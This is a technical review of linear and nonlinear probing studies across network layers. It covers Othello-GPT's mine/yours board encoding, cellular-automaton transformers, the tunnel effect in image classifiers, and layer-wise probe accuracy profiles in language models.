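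The rules of Othello determine the board after every move, so Li and colleagues could label each square as black, white or empty without error. Their linear probes did badly at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer did well. The extra capacity of the nonlinear probes alone does not explain the gain, because on an untrained network they still had error rates of 25% to 26%, compared with 27% to 29% for linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

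*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives error rates in percent. The first two columns of results come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues.

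| Layer | Black/white/empty, linear probe | Black/white/empty, nonlinear probe | Mine/yours/empty, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

Nanda and colleagues number their measurements from 0 to 7. The first measurement in the mine/yours series must come after layer 1. Its error on all three values was 9.1%, too low for layer 1's input, where a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. Their linear probes for black and white had an error rate of 37.8% at the first measurement, which suggests that the black/white series starts one layer earlier. At the other measurements, the error rate was about 25%, slightly worse than Li and colleagues'.

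The black/white and mine/yours labellings differ by an XOR with the parity of the move number. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered moves, and the reverse holds for white discs. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and 0 if it is yours, and let e be 1 if the move number is even and 0 if it is odd. The disc is black exactly when m XOR e = 1.

| m (mine) | e (even move) | Colour of the disc |
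|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | black |
| 0 | 0 | white |
| 1 | 1 | white |
| 0 | 1 | black |

The disc is black when exactly one of m and e is 1 (XOR). If a layer encodes m and e along two directions, the four combinations of their values form the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly.

On odd moves, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the hyperplane that separates "mine" from "yours" also separates black from white. On even moves, the same hyperplane separates black from white with the labels reversed. A black-versus-white probe trained on all moves has to fit these two opposite labelings, which cancel each other.

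This account also roughly predicts the size of the linear probe's error. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes' error rates for black and white are close to this, between 20% and 26%, except for the 37.8% at Nanda and colleagues' first measurement.

Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that representing the board this way is useful because the network plays both sides, so the same rules apply to "my" discs on every move. The moves in its input don't include colour, but players usually alternate, so the network can tell them apart by counting back in steps of two. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, attended only to the current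 player's moves or only to the opponent's.

The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues flipped the colour of a disc in the network's activations by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues had achieved 0.12 with a more complicated method based on their nonlinear probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently confirmed the advantage of the new labels and found that linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer version of the network.

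The Othello results support the explanation that attributes mixed values to combinations of features. Every label was correct, and the mixing came from the researchers' choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes that linear probes don't disentangle overlapping features, so even the successful labels don't show that each square has its own direction.

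The last layer offers evidence for a second possible explanation. Between layers 7 and 8, the nonlinear probe's error for colour rises from 1.7% to 4.6%, while the linear probe's error for ownership barely changes. Since colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, the turn may have become harder to read. That would fit a layer computing the next prediction, because whether a move is legal depends on who owns each disc and not on which player is called black. The evidence for a late change is weak, though, because Nanda and colleagues' own nonlinear probes for colour showed no such jump, with errors of 1.3% and 1.7% at their last two measurements. That series may, however, end at layer 7.

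Probes also lose accuracy near the end of a game. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up further, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network stops computing the full board because the simpler calculation is available, or learned the simpler calculation because it can't reliably compute the full board.

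### Cellular automata, stage by stage

Researchers in the Othello studies had to discover what the network computed. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) first worked out how a two-layer transformer could solve a task, then used probes to check whether trained networks had the predicted structure.

Kazemian and colleagues used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change together in steps. In the simplest version, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values form one of eight configurations, and a rule gives the next value for each, so there are 256 possible rules. The network receives the first few steps of an automaton with an unknown rule and must predict the rest. They also used a version with three states and 27 configurations, and a two-dimensional version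 with 32 configurations. On new deterministic rules, every network predicted all the scored cells correctly in more than 99.8% of test runs when given the true history up to each cell.

In their proposed solution, the first layer gathers the neighbouring cells that determine the next value. The second layer finds earlier places with the same configuration and averages the values that followed them. They built two kinds of network. One has enough attention heads in its first layer for each to fetch one cell and store it separately. The other has a single head, which combines all the cells into one sum, followed by a small nonlinear network (an MLP) that can separate them again.

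They fitted linear probes at five stages: after the embedding (the initial vector for each token), and after both the attention step and the MLP in layers 1 and 2. The theory predicts where each target becomes readable.

| Target of the probe | Several heads in layer 1 | One head in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration that determines the next cell | After layer 1 attention | After layer 1 MLP |
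| Probabilities for the next cell | After layer 2 attention | After layer 2 attention |

The probe results matched these predictions for both kinds of network and all three types of automaton. For deterministic rules, the researchers trained the probe on some rules and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the outcomes of a particular rule. When they blocked attention to the cells that, according to the theory, the network needs, its accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

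The two designs separate two causes of a rising layer profile. An attention step brings in information from other positions, so a configuration can become readable there because its parts have just arrived. An MLP works on one position at a time, so when the configuration becomes readable after the MLP in the single-head network, the information must already have been in that position's vector, in a form that the linear probe couldn't use as well. The MLP's nonlinear step separated values that a combined code had mixed.

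Probe accuracy for the next-cell probabilities is low at an early stage for a simpler reason, which is that the network hasn't computed them yet. They depend on the hidden rule, and the network first uses the matching examples in the second attention step. The study offers less evidence about values that become mixed late, since it was designed to find where each target first becomes readable.

### From small networks to large ones

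The mathematical parts of these findings hold for networks of any size. Colour is always an XOR of ownership and turn, and a feature that accounts for 1% of the variation can be perfectly separable in a large language model too. Only experiments can show how often large networks use such codes, and results from small networks can be misleading.

One reason is that they have more spare directions in the last layer. The Othello network uses 512 numbers to choose among 60 moves, which leaves at least 453 directions that can store the board without affecting the prediction. Llama-3.1-8B has far more tokens than dimensions, so it has no comparably large set of spare directions. Ownership staying 99.5% readable in the Othello network's last layer is therefore weak evidence that a language model's last layer would preserve a value equally well.

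These experiments also barely test superposition. Three possible states for each of 64 squares need at most 128 independent directions, which fit easily into 512 dimensions. None of the experiments increased the number of unrelated active features while keeping the concept the same, so they neither support nor rule out interference as a cause of mixing.

Concepts such as shape, colour and texture also tend to be correlated outside the laboratory. Hermann and Lampinen tested the effect of correlation by making a second concept match the trained one in a growing share of images. Probe accuracy for the second concept generally stayed at or below its level in an untrained network, and rose slightly above it only when the match reached 90%. Moderate correlations therefore weren't enough to make the second concept easier to decode than before training in their networks, which they trained on only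 4,900 images each.

Some of the findings have held up in larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello task with seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board, though still only for Othello. *Representation biases* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and colleagues, cites work that found similar biases between features in larger models with more natural training data. The finding that networks suppress unused concepts is harder to extend to language models, because a network can use far more concepts to predict varied text than to predict a label with seven values.

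## Image classifiers measured layer by layer

Alain and Bengio found that probe accuracy in three image classifiers rose at almost every layer from input to output. But their probes predicted the same classes that the networks had learned to predict, so accuracy for other concepts could change quite differently across the layers.

### The classes the network learned

The smallest network, for handwritten digits, has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, with probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. With random weights, probe error already fell to 2%, so training can lower the error at the output by at most two percentage points. After training, test error fell at every step except for a small kink at the first fully connected layer, before its ReLU. This step is an affine map, which can only keep or lose linear separability. The convolutions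 are also affine, so any gain from them must come from making a good hyperplane easier to find from limited data.

ResNet-50 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, so random guessing has an error rate of 0.999. It has 16 residual blocks in four stages. The probes used one number per channel, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Numbers given to each probe | Error after the stage's first block | Error after its last block |
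|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, between the second and third stages. Wider layers could explain some of the improvement, since they gave later probes more numbers to use. But 0.53 of the total fall of 0.68 happened within stages, where the width stays the same. The starting error of 0.99 is less informative because, if Alain and Bengio pooled the input in the same way, that probe had only the average red, green and blue of each picture.

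In Inception v3, after two weeks of training, probe error also fell almost perfectly steadily with depth. At 13 of the 17 places tested, the probes used a sample of 1,000 numbers, less than 1% of the layer, so these error rates are probably higher than probes on the whole layers would give.

This regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, because the training loss only rewards linear separability in the last layer. Separability in earlier layers is a by-product, and it doesn't always appear. Alain and Bengio also built a network for handwritten digits that was deliberately too deep, with 128 layers and a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, even though their weights weren't zero.

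### Position, size and pose

An object's position can become easier to read out linearly in the later layers of an image classifier, even though the object's name doesn't depend on where it is in the picture. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, found this pattern in both macaques and an artificial network. They recorded neural activity in the monkeys at two stages of the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of 64 objects, which varied in position, size and pose and appeared in front of unrelated photographs. Linear readouts of position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio were all more accurate at the later stage, the inferior temporal cortex, where they matched human performance. The artificial network, which was trained to categorise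 objects, showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best readout of every property.

The cluttered backgrounds probably explain much of this. A linear probe on pixels gives each pixel a fixed weight, so it can't distinguish the object from the background. Later layers respond more to objects than to backgrounds, and if they keep some information about location, a probe can read the object's position from them. In dSprites, every white pixel belongs to the figure, so a weighted sum of pixels already gives a good estimate of its position. Probe accuracy for position could therefore rise across layers for photographs and fall for simple figures, even in the same network.

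These results don't necessarily contradict Hermann and Lampinen's finding that their networks suppressed the concepts they weren't trained on. Hong and colleagues compared earlier stages with later ones, whereas Hermann and Lampinen compared a trained layer with the same layer before training. A concept can become easier to read with depth and still be less readable than it was before training. The tasks also differed, because Hermann and Lampinen's networks had to distinguish only seven values on Trifeature, while the network in the macaque study learned many object categories.

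*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a decline for another property, shape, in the human visual cortex. The score for shape fell from 18% in the first visual area to 10% at the front of the ventral stream, while the score for category rose from −6% to 40%. Each score compares the distances between brain responses with those expected if only that property mattered, so it measures how much the property contributes to the distances. A property that contributes little can still be linearly separable, as Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature was. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports a direct test of readability, in which orientation could be decoded at every stage of the macaque ventral stream, though with varying accuracy. It also reports units that respond to orientation in the top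 layers of deep networks.

### The tunnel effect

Researchers have also probed classifiers for classes that were not in their training data. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) argues that large classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, the "extractor", make the trained classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the "tunnel", compress the activations and add little to accuracy. The paper defines the start of the tunnel as the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In VGG-19, this was layer 7 on CIFAR-10 and layer 8 on CIFAR-100. In ResNet-34, it was layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

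By this standard, Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 has no tunnel. Its last probe was 69% accurate, and the probe one block earlier reached only 61%, below the 66% threshold (95% of 69%).

Within the tunnel of VGG-19, the activations of each class moved closer to their centre and the centres moved apart, much as in neural collapse. Masarczyk and colleagues also counted the directions in which the activations had a variance of at least a thousandth of the largest. This count fell to about the number of classes by the end of the network.

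They then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these new classes decreased within the tunnel and was usually highest at the last layer before it. This is expected if the network discards values it doesn't need. The count of directions is weaker evidence because it can miss a faint but separable value. A direction with a thousandth of the largest variance still has a standard deviation about 1/32 of the largest.

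Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is universal. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 classes from ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes for the trained classes and for eight other image sets. Their main measure was

retained performance = 100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer),

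calculated on the other image sets. A value of 100% means that there is no tunnel. Averaged over those sets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, 13 retained 80% to 90%, eight retained 90% to 95%, and four retained more. The table shows comparisons between groups of these networks. VGGm is a modified version of VGG, and augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

| Comparison | Retained performance |
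|---|---|
| Without augmentation / with augmentation | 64% / 78% |
| 11-layer VGGm / 17-layer VGGm | 89% / 69% |
| Pooling in all five stages / no pooling in the first two | 65% / 84% |
| 17-layer VGGm / ResNet-18 | 77% / 67% |

In the last comparison, ResNet-18 retained less than VGGm, even though ResNet-18 has residual connections and VGGm doesn't. Yang and colleagues' results suggested that residual connections preserve values, but here they evidently weren't enough to prevent the loss. Harun and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-18's larger first filter.

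The number of classes had one of the strongest effects on the tunnel. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened it. Adding more images per class made relatively little difference. This may be partly because ten class means span at most nine dimensions, while a hundred can span 99. A network trained on more classes therefore has to keep more directions, and some of them may also separate classes that were not in its training data.

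Harun and colleagues downloaded eight widely used ImageNet networks and found no tunnels in most of them and weak ones in the two versions of ResNet-50. Some of the networks had been trained to classify images into 1,000 classes, and others had been trained on the same images without labels. Masarczyk and colleagues had worked only with small images and at most 100 classes, so their description seems to fit networks trained on small datasets better than it fits large classifiers.

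The two studies also differ on whether the tunnel's layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. When they attached the tunnel from the second round of training to the extractor from the first, accuracy on the first task barely changed, from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two halves of their 100 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 74% to 54%.

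A layer can make the trained classes easier to read while making other classes harder to read. In a 17-layer VGGm trained on 32 × 32 images, accuracy on other image sets declined from layer 9, but the trained classes didn't reach 95% of their final accuracy until layer 14.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, kept the classes the same but fitted new probes on images that differed systematically from the training set. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on distorted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on distorted CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, the corresponding differences were +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points, small enough that choosing the best of several layers could account for the gains. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the digit during training, but the relationship changes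 in the test. The large gain there fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network can suppress shape when colour is an easier cue.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in compression. Compressing each class into a tight cluster can make unfamiliar images easier to detect, but it may also remove features that would help classify them.

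### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Probes don't measure how close together the images of a class lie. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured this directly. For each activation xᵢ in a batch, imagine choosing another activation at random, with nearer ones more likely. The probability of choosing xⱼ is proportional to

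exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T),

where the temperature T controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If pᵢ is the total probability of choosing a neighbour from the same class as xᵢ, the loss for a batch of b points is

−(1/b) Σ log pᵢ.

The loss is near zero when almost every likely neighbour of a point shares its class. At a low temperature, only the nearest points affect the loss. Frosst and colleagues use the temperature that gives the lowest loss, so they don't have to choose one themselves.

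They call a high loss "entanglement", but a linear probe can still separate classes that are entangled in this sense. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the other has points at (0, 1) and (10, 1). A horizontal line at height ½ separates them perfectly. Yet each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class, and the only other point in its own class is 10 units away. At T = 1, the loss is about 99. Raising the temperature lowers it towards log 3 ≈ 1.1, the loss from choosing among the other three points at random, so by this measure the classes are no better organised than chance.

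The loss can also be low when the classes are not linearly separable. If there is a tight cluster at each corner of a square, labeled as in XOR, the loss is almost zero because every point is surrounded by its own class, but no hyperplane gets more than three of the four clusters right. Frosst and colleagues note that a low loss doesn't require each class to form a single cluster.

In "Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss", Frosst, Papernot and Hinton measured this loss in the layers of a ResNet's last block during training on CIFAR-10. The loss is lower when images are closer to others of their own class than to images of other classes. It first dropped sharply in every layer, then rose again in all but the block's output, where it continued to fall. They suggest that the earlier layers were learning features that several classes share, so images from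 different classes became neighbours.

To test whether such mixing is harmful, they added a term to the training objective that pushed different classes closer together in the hidden layers, while the cross-entropy term still required correct answers at the output. Average test accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. An automated search over settings that pushed classes together or pulled them apart selected a strong push together. The gains are small, but they show that a classifier can be at least as accurate without well-separated clusters in its hidden layers.

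### Probes and clusters in the same networks

Doimo compared linear probes with clustering in ResNet152 and a vision transformer, using 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes. He trained the probes on five sixths of the images and tested them on the rest. The clustering method, which used no labels, estimated how densely the activations were packed around each point, found density peaks separated by clearly sparser regions, and assigned each point to a peak. He compared these clusters with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match.

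In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost linearly and reached its maximum only after layer 151. Clusters matching the classes were absent for most of that rise, then formed within a few layers. The table gives the index and a more local measure, the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its class.

| Layer | Neighbours of the same class | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 20% | 0.02 |
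| 148 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 151 | 70% | 0.4 |
| 153 | 83% | 0.6 |

Neighbourhoods began to match the classes at earlier layers than clusters did. At layer 148, half of an image's neighbours already shared its class, but the clusters still matched the classes poorly, because one dense region can contain many classes in different parts.

The order was different in the vision transformer, where clusters for the 300 classes started to appear around block 13 and probe accuracy levelled off around block 18. For the broader division into animals and objects, the corresponding blocks were 7 and 11. (The thesis lists 7 and 13 the other way round, but its other results fit this reading.) Doimo compared the start of clustering with the end of the rise in probe accuracy. The probes had already been improving for many blocks when the clusters started to appear, so these results don't show that clustering came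 before separability.

The index also penalises splitting a class into two clusters, which doesn't affect a probe if a hyperplane can easily separate both from everything else. The vision transformer's final layer contained about 605 clusters for 300 classes. Merging classes lowers the index too. In VGG19's final layer, nearly two thirds of the images were mostly in large clusters that combined several classes, and the index was 0.33. It was only 0.05 in AlexNet's final layer, although the network picks its answer from the scores in that layer.

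### Why separability can come first

Doimo points out that a probe is trained on labels, so it can divide a cloud of even density, while a clustering method can only separate groups that have a sparse region between them. This difference grows in high dimensions. Suppose two concept values form Gaussian clouds whose means are four standard deviations apart along one direction. The best hyperplane separates them with 98% accuracy, although the clouds have the same mean and spread in every other direction.

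Those other directions change the distances between images but not the hyperplane. If the layer has only the one informative direction, a random image is nearer to an image with the other value than to one with the same value in about 5% of cases. With 100 directions in total, this rises to 33%, and with 1,000 to 44%, close to the 50% expected if the value had no effect on distance. The best linear accuracy stays at 98% throughout. Squared distance adds up the differences in all directions, so with many directions the variation unrelated to the concept outweighs the gap between the two values.

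A layer can therefore create clusters without making the values more separable, by shrinking the directions that don't help separate them. An injective affine map can turn a cloud with no visible structure into two compact groups while leaving D-LSM and the best linear accuracy unchanged. The tunnel in VGG-19 fits this pattern, since its classes kept contracting after probe accuracy had nearly levelled off.

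## Language models measured layer by layer

In image classifiers, probe accuracy for the trained classes usually peaks near the output, where the network predicts one of those classes. A language model's output layer predicts the next token instead, so training doesn't directly require a concept such as sentiment or truth to be most separable there. Researchers have found three patterns of probe accuracy across the layers of language models: an early plateau, a peak in the middle layers followed by a late decline, and a rise to the last layer.

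### Profiles from nine sets of text

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, found all three shapes, sometimes within one model. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine two-label text datasets. At every layer they trained a linear probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They took the activations from a normalisation step between each layer's attention and its MLP, so even their last measurement comes before the network's final MLP. They don't say which token's vector they used, or whether they averaged several.

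The table gives probe accuracy in percent for seven of the sets in Llama 2 7B, at six depths.

| Data set | What the probe predicts | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Whether a city is in the stated country | 48.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 73.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| Coinflip | Whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it | 54.5 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
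| Counterfact | Whether a factual statement is true | 49.3 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| StrategyQA | Answer to a yes/no question that takes several steps | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| HateEval | Whether a tweet is hate speech | 72.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| STSA | Sentiment of a sentence from a review | 67.8 | 51.3 | 84.7 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 |

Probe performance on Cities and IMDb levels off by the middle of the network. On Coinflip, Counterfact and StrategyQA, it peaks in the middle and then drops 6 to 10 points. On STSA, it is still rising at the last layer, and on HateEval, it stays flat for many layers before rising again at the last one.

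At a quarter of the depth, the probe still ranks STSA's positive sentences above its negative ones well, with an AUC of 0.913, although the table shows only 51.3% for that layer. (AUC is the chance that a random positive input gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The table's figure is low because the probe put its threshold in the wrong place and called nearly all the sentences positive. AUC rises more gently than the table's percentages, from 0.913 at that layer to 0.984 at the last, but it still rises to the end.

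### Early plateaus

Probe accuracy can also stay flat while the labels become easier to separate over the early layers. On CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, probes on Llama 2 7B scored between 73% and 75% at all six depths. Jin and colleagues concluded that the models already understand this task in shallow layers, but the first-layer probe was giving nearly every statement the more common label. Its F1 score was 0.03, and F1 is close to zero when a classifier almost never finds the rarer label. By a quarter of the depth, F1 had risen to 0.44 with no gain in accuracy.

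Plateaus that start at the first layer are most plausible when single words settle the value. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, studied 175 concepts, such as animals, professions and emotions, with up to 50 example words each. They fed every word to the model on its own and recorded only whether each of the layer's numbers was positive or negative. If a number is positive for a share p⁺ of the concept's words and a share p⁻ of the rest of the vocabulary, its score is

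(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2,

and the concept's score is that of its best number. Averaged over the concepts, this score stayed between about 0.85 and 0.92 at every layer of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Random sets of words rarely exceeded 0.65, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of several thousand numbers. But a model that reads "sparrow" with no context has little to work out. The word already determines the value, and a flat profile is what one would expect.

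Toxicity in whole sentences shows a similar pattern. Nalagatla and colleagues classified web text by counting signs, with weights learned from labelled examples. Across eight models, AUC reached 0.80 to 0.89 by 12% to 17% of the depth. It peaked at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for ordinary linear probes.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, where they place toxicity late in the network. They gave Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, 5,000 examples of each value and took the last token's vector. Their probe direction w is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1. They then looked for the layer where the average score w·h of the positive examples rises most steeply, which was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. The score for sentiment also rose most steeply in the later layers.

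A score can rise even when accuracy does not. If a layer doubled all its activations, the score would double, but the values would be no easier to separate. Palit and colleagues' accuracy curves show that toxicity is linearly decodable from the early layers in both models they tested. They chose the score because residual connections carry information forward, so high accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the layer computed anything. Their result is about where the model strengthens a concept's direction most, and it is compatible with accuracy levelling off early.

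The toxicity data also make it easy for a probe to succeed in early layers. Each toxic sentence is paired with a polite version on the same topic, so offensive words can distinguish the two but topic can't. Palit and colleagues found that two first-layer features, which respond to expletives, slurs and insults about intelligence, account for much of the probe's score. Truthfulness had no such early marker in Gemma-2-2B, but in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B its steepest rise came at layer 1. Of these two models, the finding that truthfulness forms mid-network therefore applies only to Gemma.

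### Middle peaks

The late decline can be much larger than in Llama 2 7B. In Gemma 7B, probe accuracy on Coinflip fell from 88.0% at two thirds of the depth to 57.0% at the last layer, and accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 73.3% to 60.4%. Only 100 of Coinflip's 500 questions are used for testing, but the resulting standard error of three to five points is far too small to explain a 31-point drop. Jin and colleagues describe the accuracy curves for both datasets as bell-shaped in all nine models.

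*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports the same pattern for a very different concept, how concrete or abstract people rate something to be. In models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined later.

In *Layer by Layer*, the broadest comparison, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned each text into one vector per layer and scored each layer on 32 tasks from a standard text-embedding benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, for BERT, which fills in masked words, and for Mamba, which has a different architecture. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed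 layer slightly favours the middle, but this is unlikely to explain a gain as large as 16%.

These scores measure more than linear separability. Some of the 32 tasks are classification, which works much like a probe, but others are clustering and reranking, which depend on distances between vectors. As in the image classifiers, a layer can do badly on clustering and reranking even when its classes are linearly separable.

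Skean and colleagues' explanation for the middle peak has the same limitation. They measure how evenly the activations spread over directions. If λᵢ is the variation along direction i and pᵢ is its share of the total, the measure is the entropy

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is large when many directions matter and small when a few dominate. In Pythia it dips in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues argue that the network compresses its input there, discarding noise and keeping what matters. But suppose two directions have equal variation and a layer shrinks one of them to a tenth of its length. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, and no probe with free weights does any worse or better. So the dip may well help tasks based on distance, but it can't by itself explain a peak in linear separability.

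Two other studies offer weaker support. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* places the signal for relations between words in the middle layers. Its probes classify the relation between two words as synonym, antonym, more general term, more specific term or unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, accuracy at the best layer exceeds the average over all layers by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the relation, and the depth of the peak is very uncertain. Average accuracy also dropped by 25 points when the researchers tested the probes on a new sentence template, and by 17 when they used only the word pair. Accuracy at the best layer held up fairly well on the new template.

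Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (2026), probed four instruction-tuned models for 16 categories of task and found that probe accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral-7B. The study's 215 prompts, about 13 per category, are too few to rank single layers with any confidence. Bouwens acknowledges this and compares only early, middle and late phases. The order in which categories become readable also depends on how one rescales the activations. The order from the standard method had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the order from raw activations, and 0.10 with the order found after scaling each vector to the same length.

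### Rises towards the output

The rises in STSA and HateEval are the best counterexamples to a general late decline, because they come from the same models and procedure as the declines. In Gemma 7B, HateEval also rises from 78.4% in the middle of the network to its highest value, 82.0%, at the end, but STSA peaks at 93.6% at two thirds of the depth and ends at 92.0%.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that probe accuracy rose steadily across the layers of GPT-2 and more steeply in GPT-2-medium. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in each prompt and trained probes to distinguish three types of prompt: sentiment, addition and factual questions. This is weak evidence. Such prompts differ so obviously in vocabulary that probes should succeed at the first layer, yet average accuracy at GPT-2's final layer was only 60%, which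 suggests that the probes had too few examples. For GPT-2-medium's final layer, the paper gives 73% in one place and nearly 90% in another.

Another kind of value becomes readable late because the model must first retrieve it. Nalagatla and colleagues followed the prompt "the capital of France is" through the layers, comparing the signs at the last position with those of single words. The general category was readable long before the specific value. At 12% of the depth, the closest words were "capital", "city" and "currency". At 38%, several capitals were near, including London and Madrid, and Paris dominated only at about 75%. On a larger set of such prompts and across eight models, this method picked the right answer from a list of candidates 68% to 80% of the time at its best layer, which lay between 74% and 89% of the depth.

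### Do harder concepts need deeper layers?

Jin and colleagues conclude that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, if at all. This is partly true by definition, because they call a data set complex if probes succeed on it only in deep layers or not at all. They also measured difficulty independently, by asking Llama 3 8B Instruct the questions and recording its accuracy. The two measures match only roughly. The model scored 77% on Cities and 94% on IMDb, although probes separate Cities almost perfectly. It scored 56% on CommonClaim, which they count as easy.

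Their measure of depth, the "converging point", also has a problem. It is meant to mark where accuracy stops improving, but they define it as the last layer whose accuracy differs by less than 3% from that of the layer before. Whenever accuracy is flat or falling slowly near the output, this definition puts the converging point at the model's final layer. They report many early converging points, so they presumably calculated something else, and comparisons based on this measure are hard to check. They do find that larger models in a family reach higher peak accuracy, usually at an earlier relative depth.

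Probe accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. In Llama 2 7B, the best accuracy is 99.7% on Cities and 79.7% on Counterfact, although both datasets test whether a statement is true. Cities repeats one sentence pattern about where a city is, while Counterfact has more varied statements, some about obscure places. The depth at which true and false statements become separable therefore means little unless the dataset is also given.

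A clearer reason for depth is that some values have to be computed. In Coinflip, the coin is still heads up if the number of flips is even, which is the XOR problem with more inputs. If four people each flip the coin or leave it, a linear probe given only who flipped can classify at most 11 of the 16 patterns correctly, or 69%. A probe in the middle of Llama 2 7B reaches 91.5%, so the earlier layers have probably computed the answer, or much of it. Sentiment usually doesn't require this step, since words like "worst" already favour one value.

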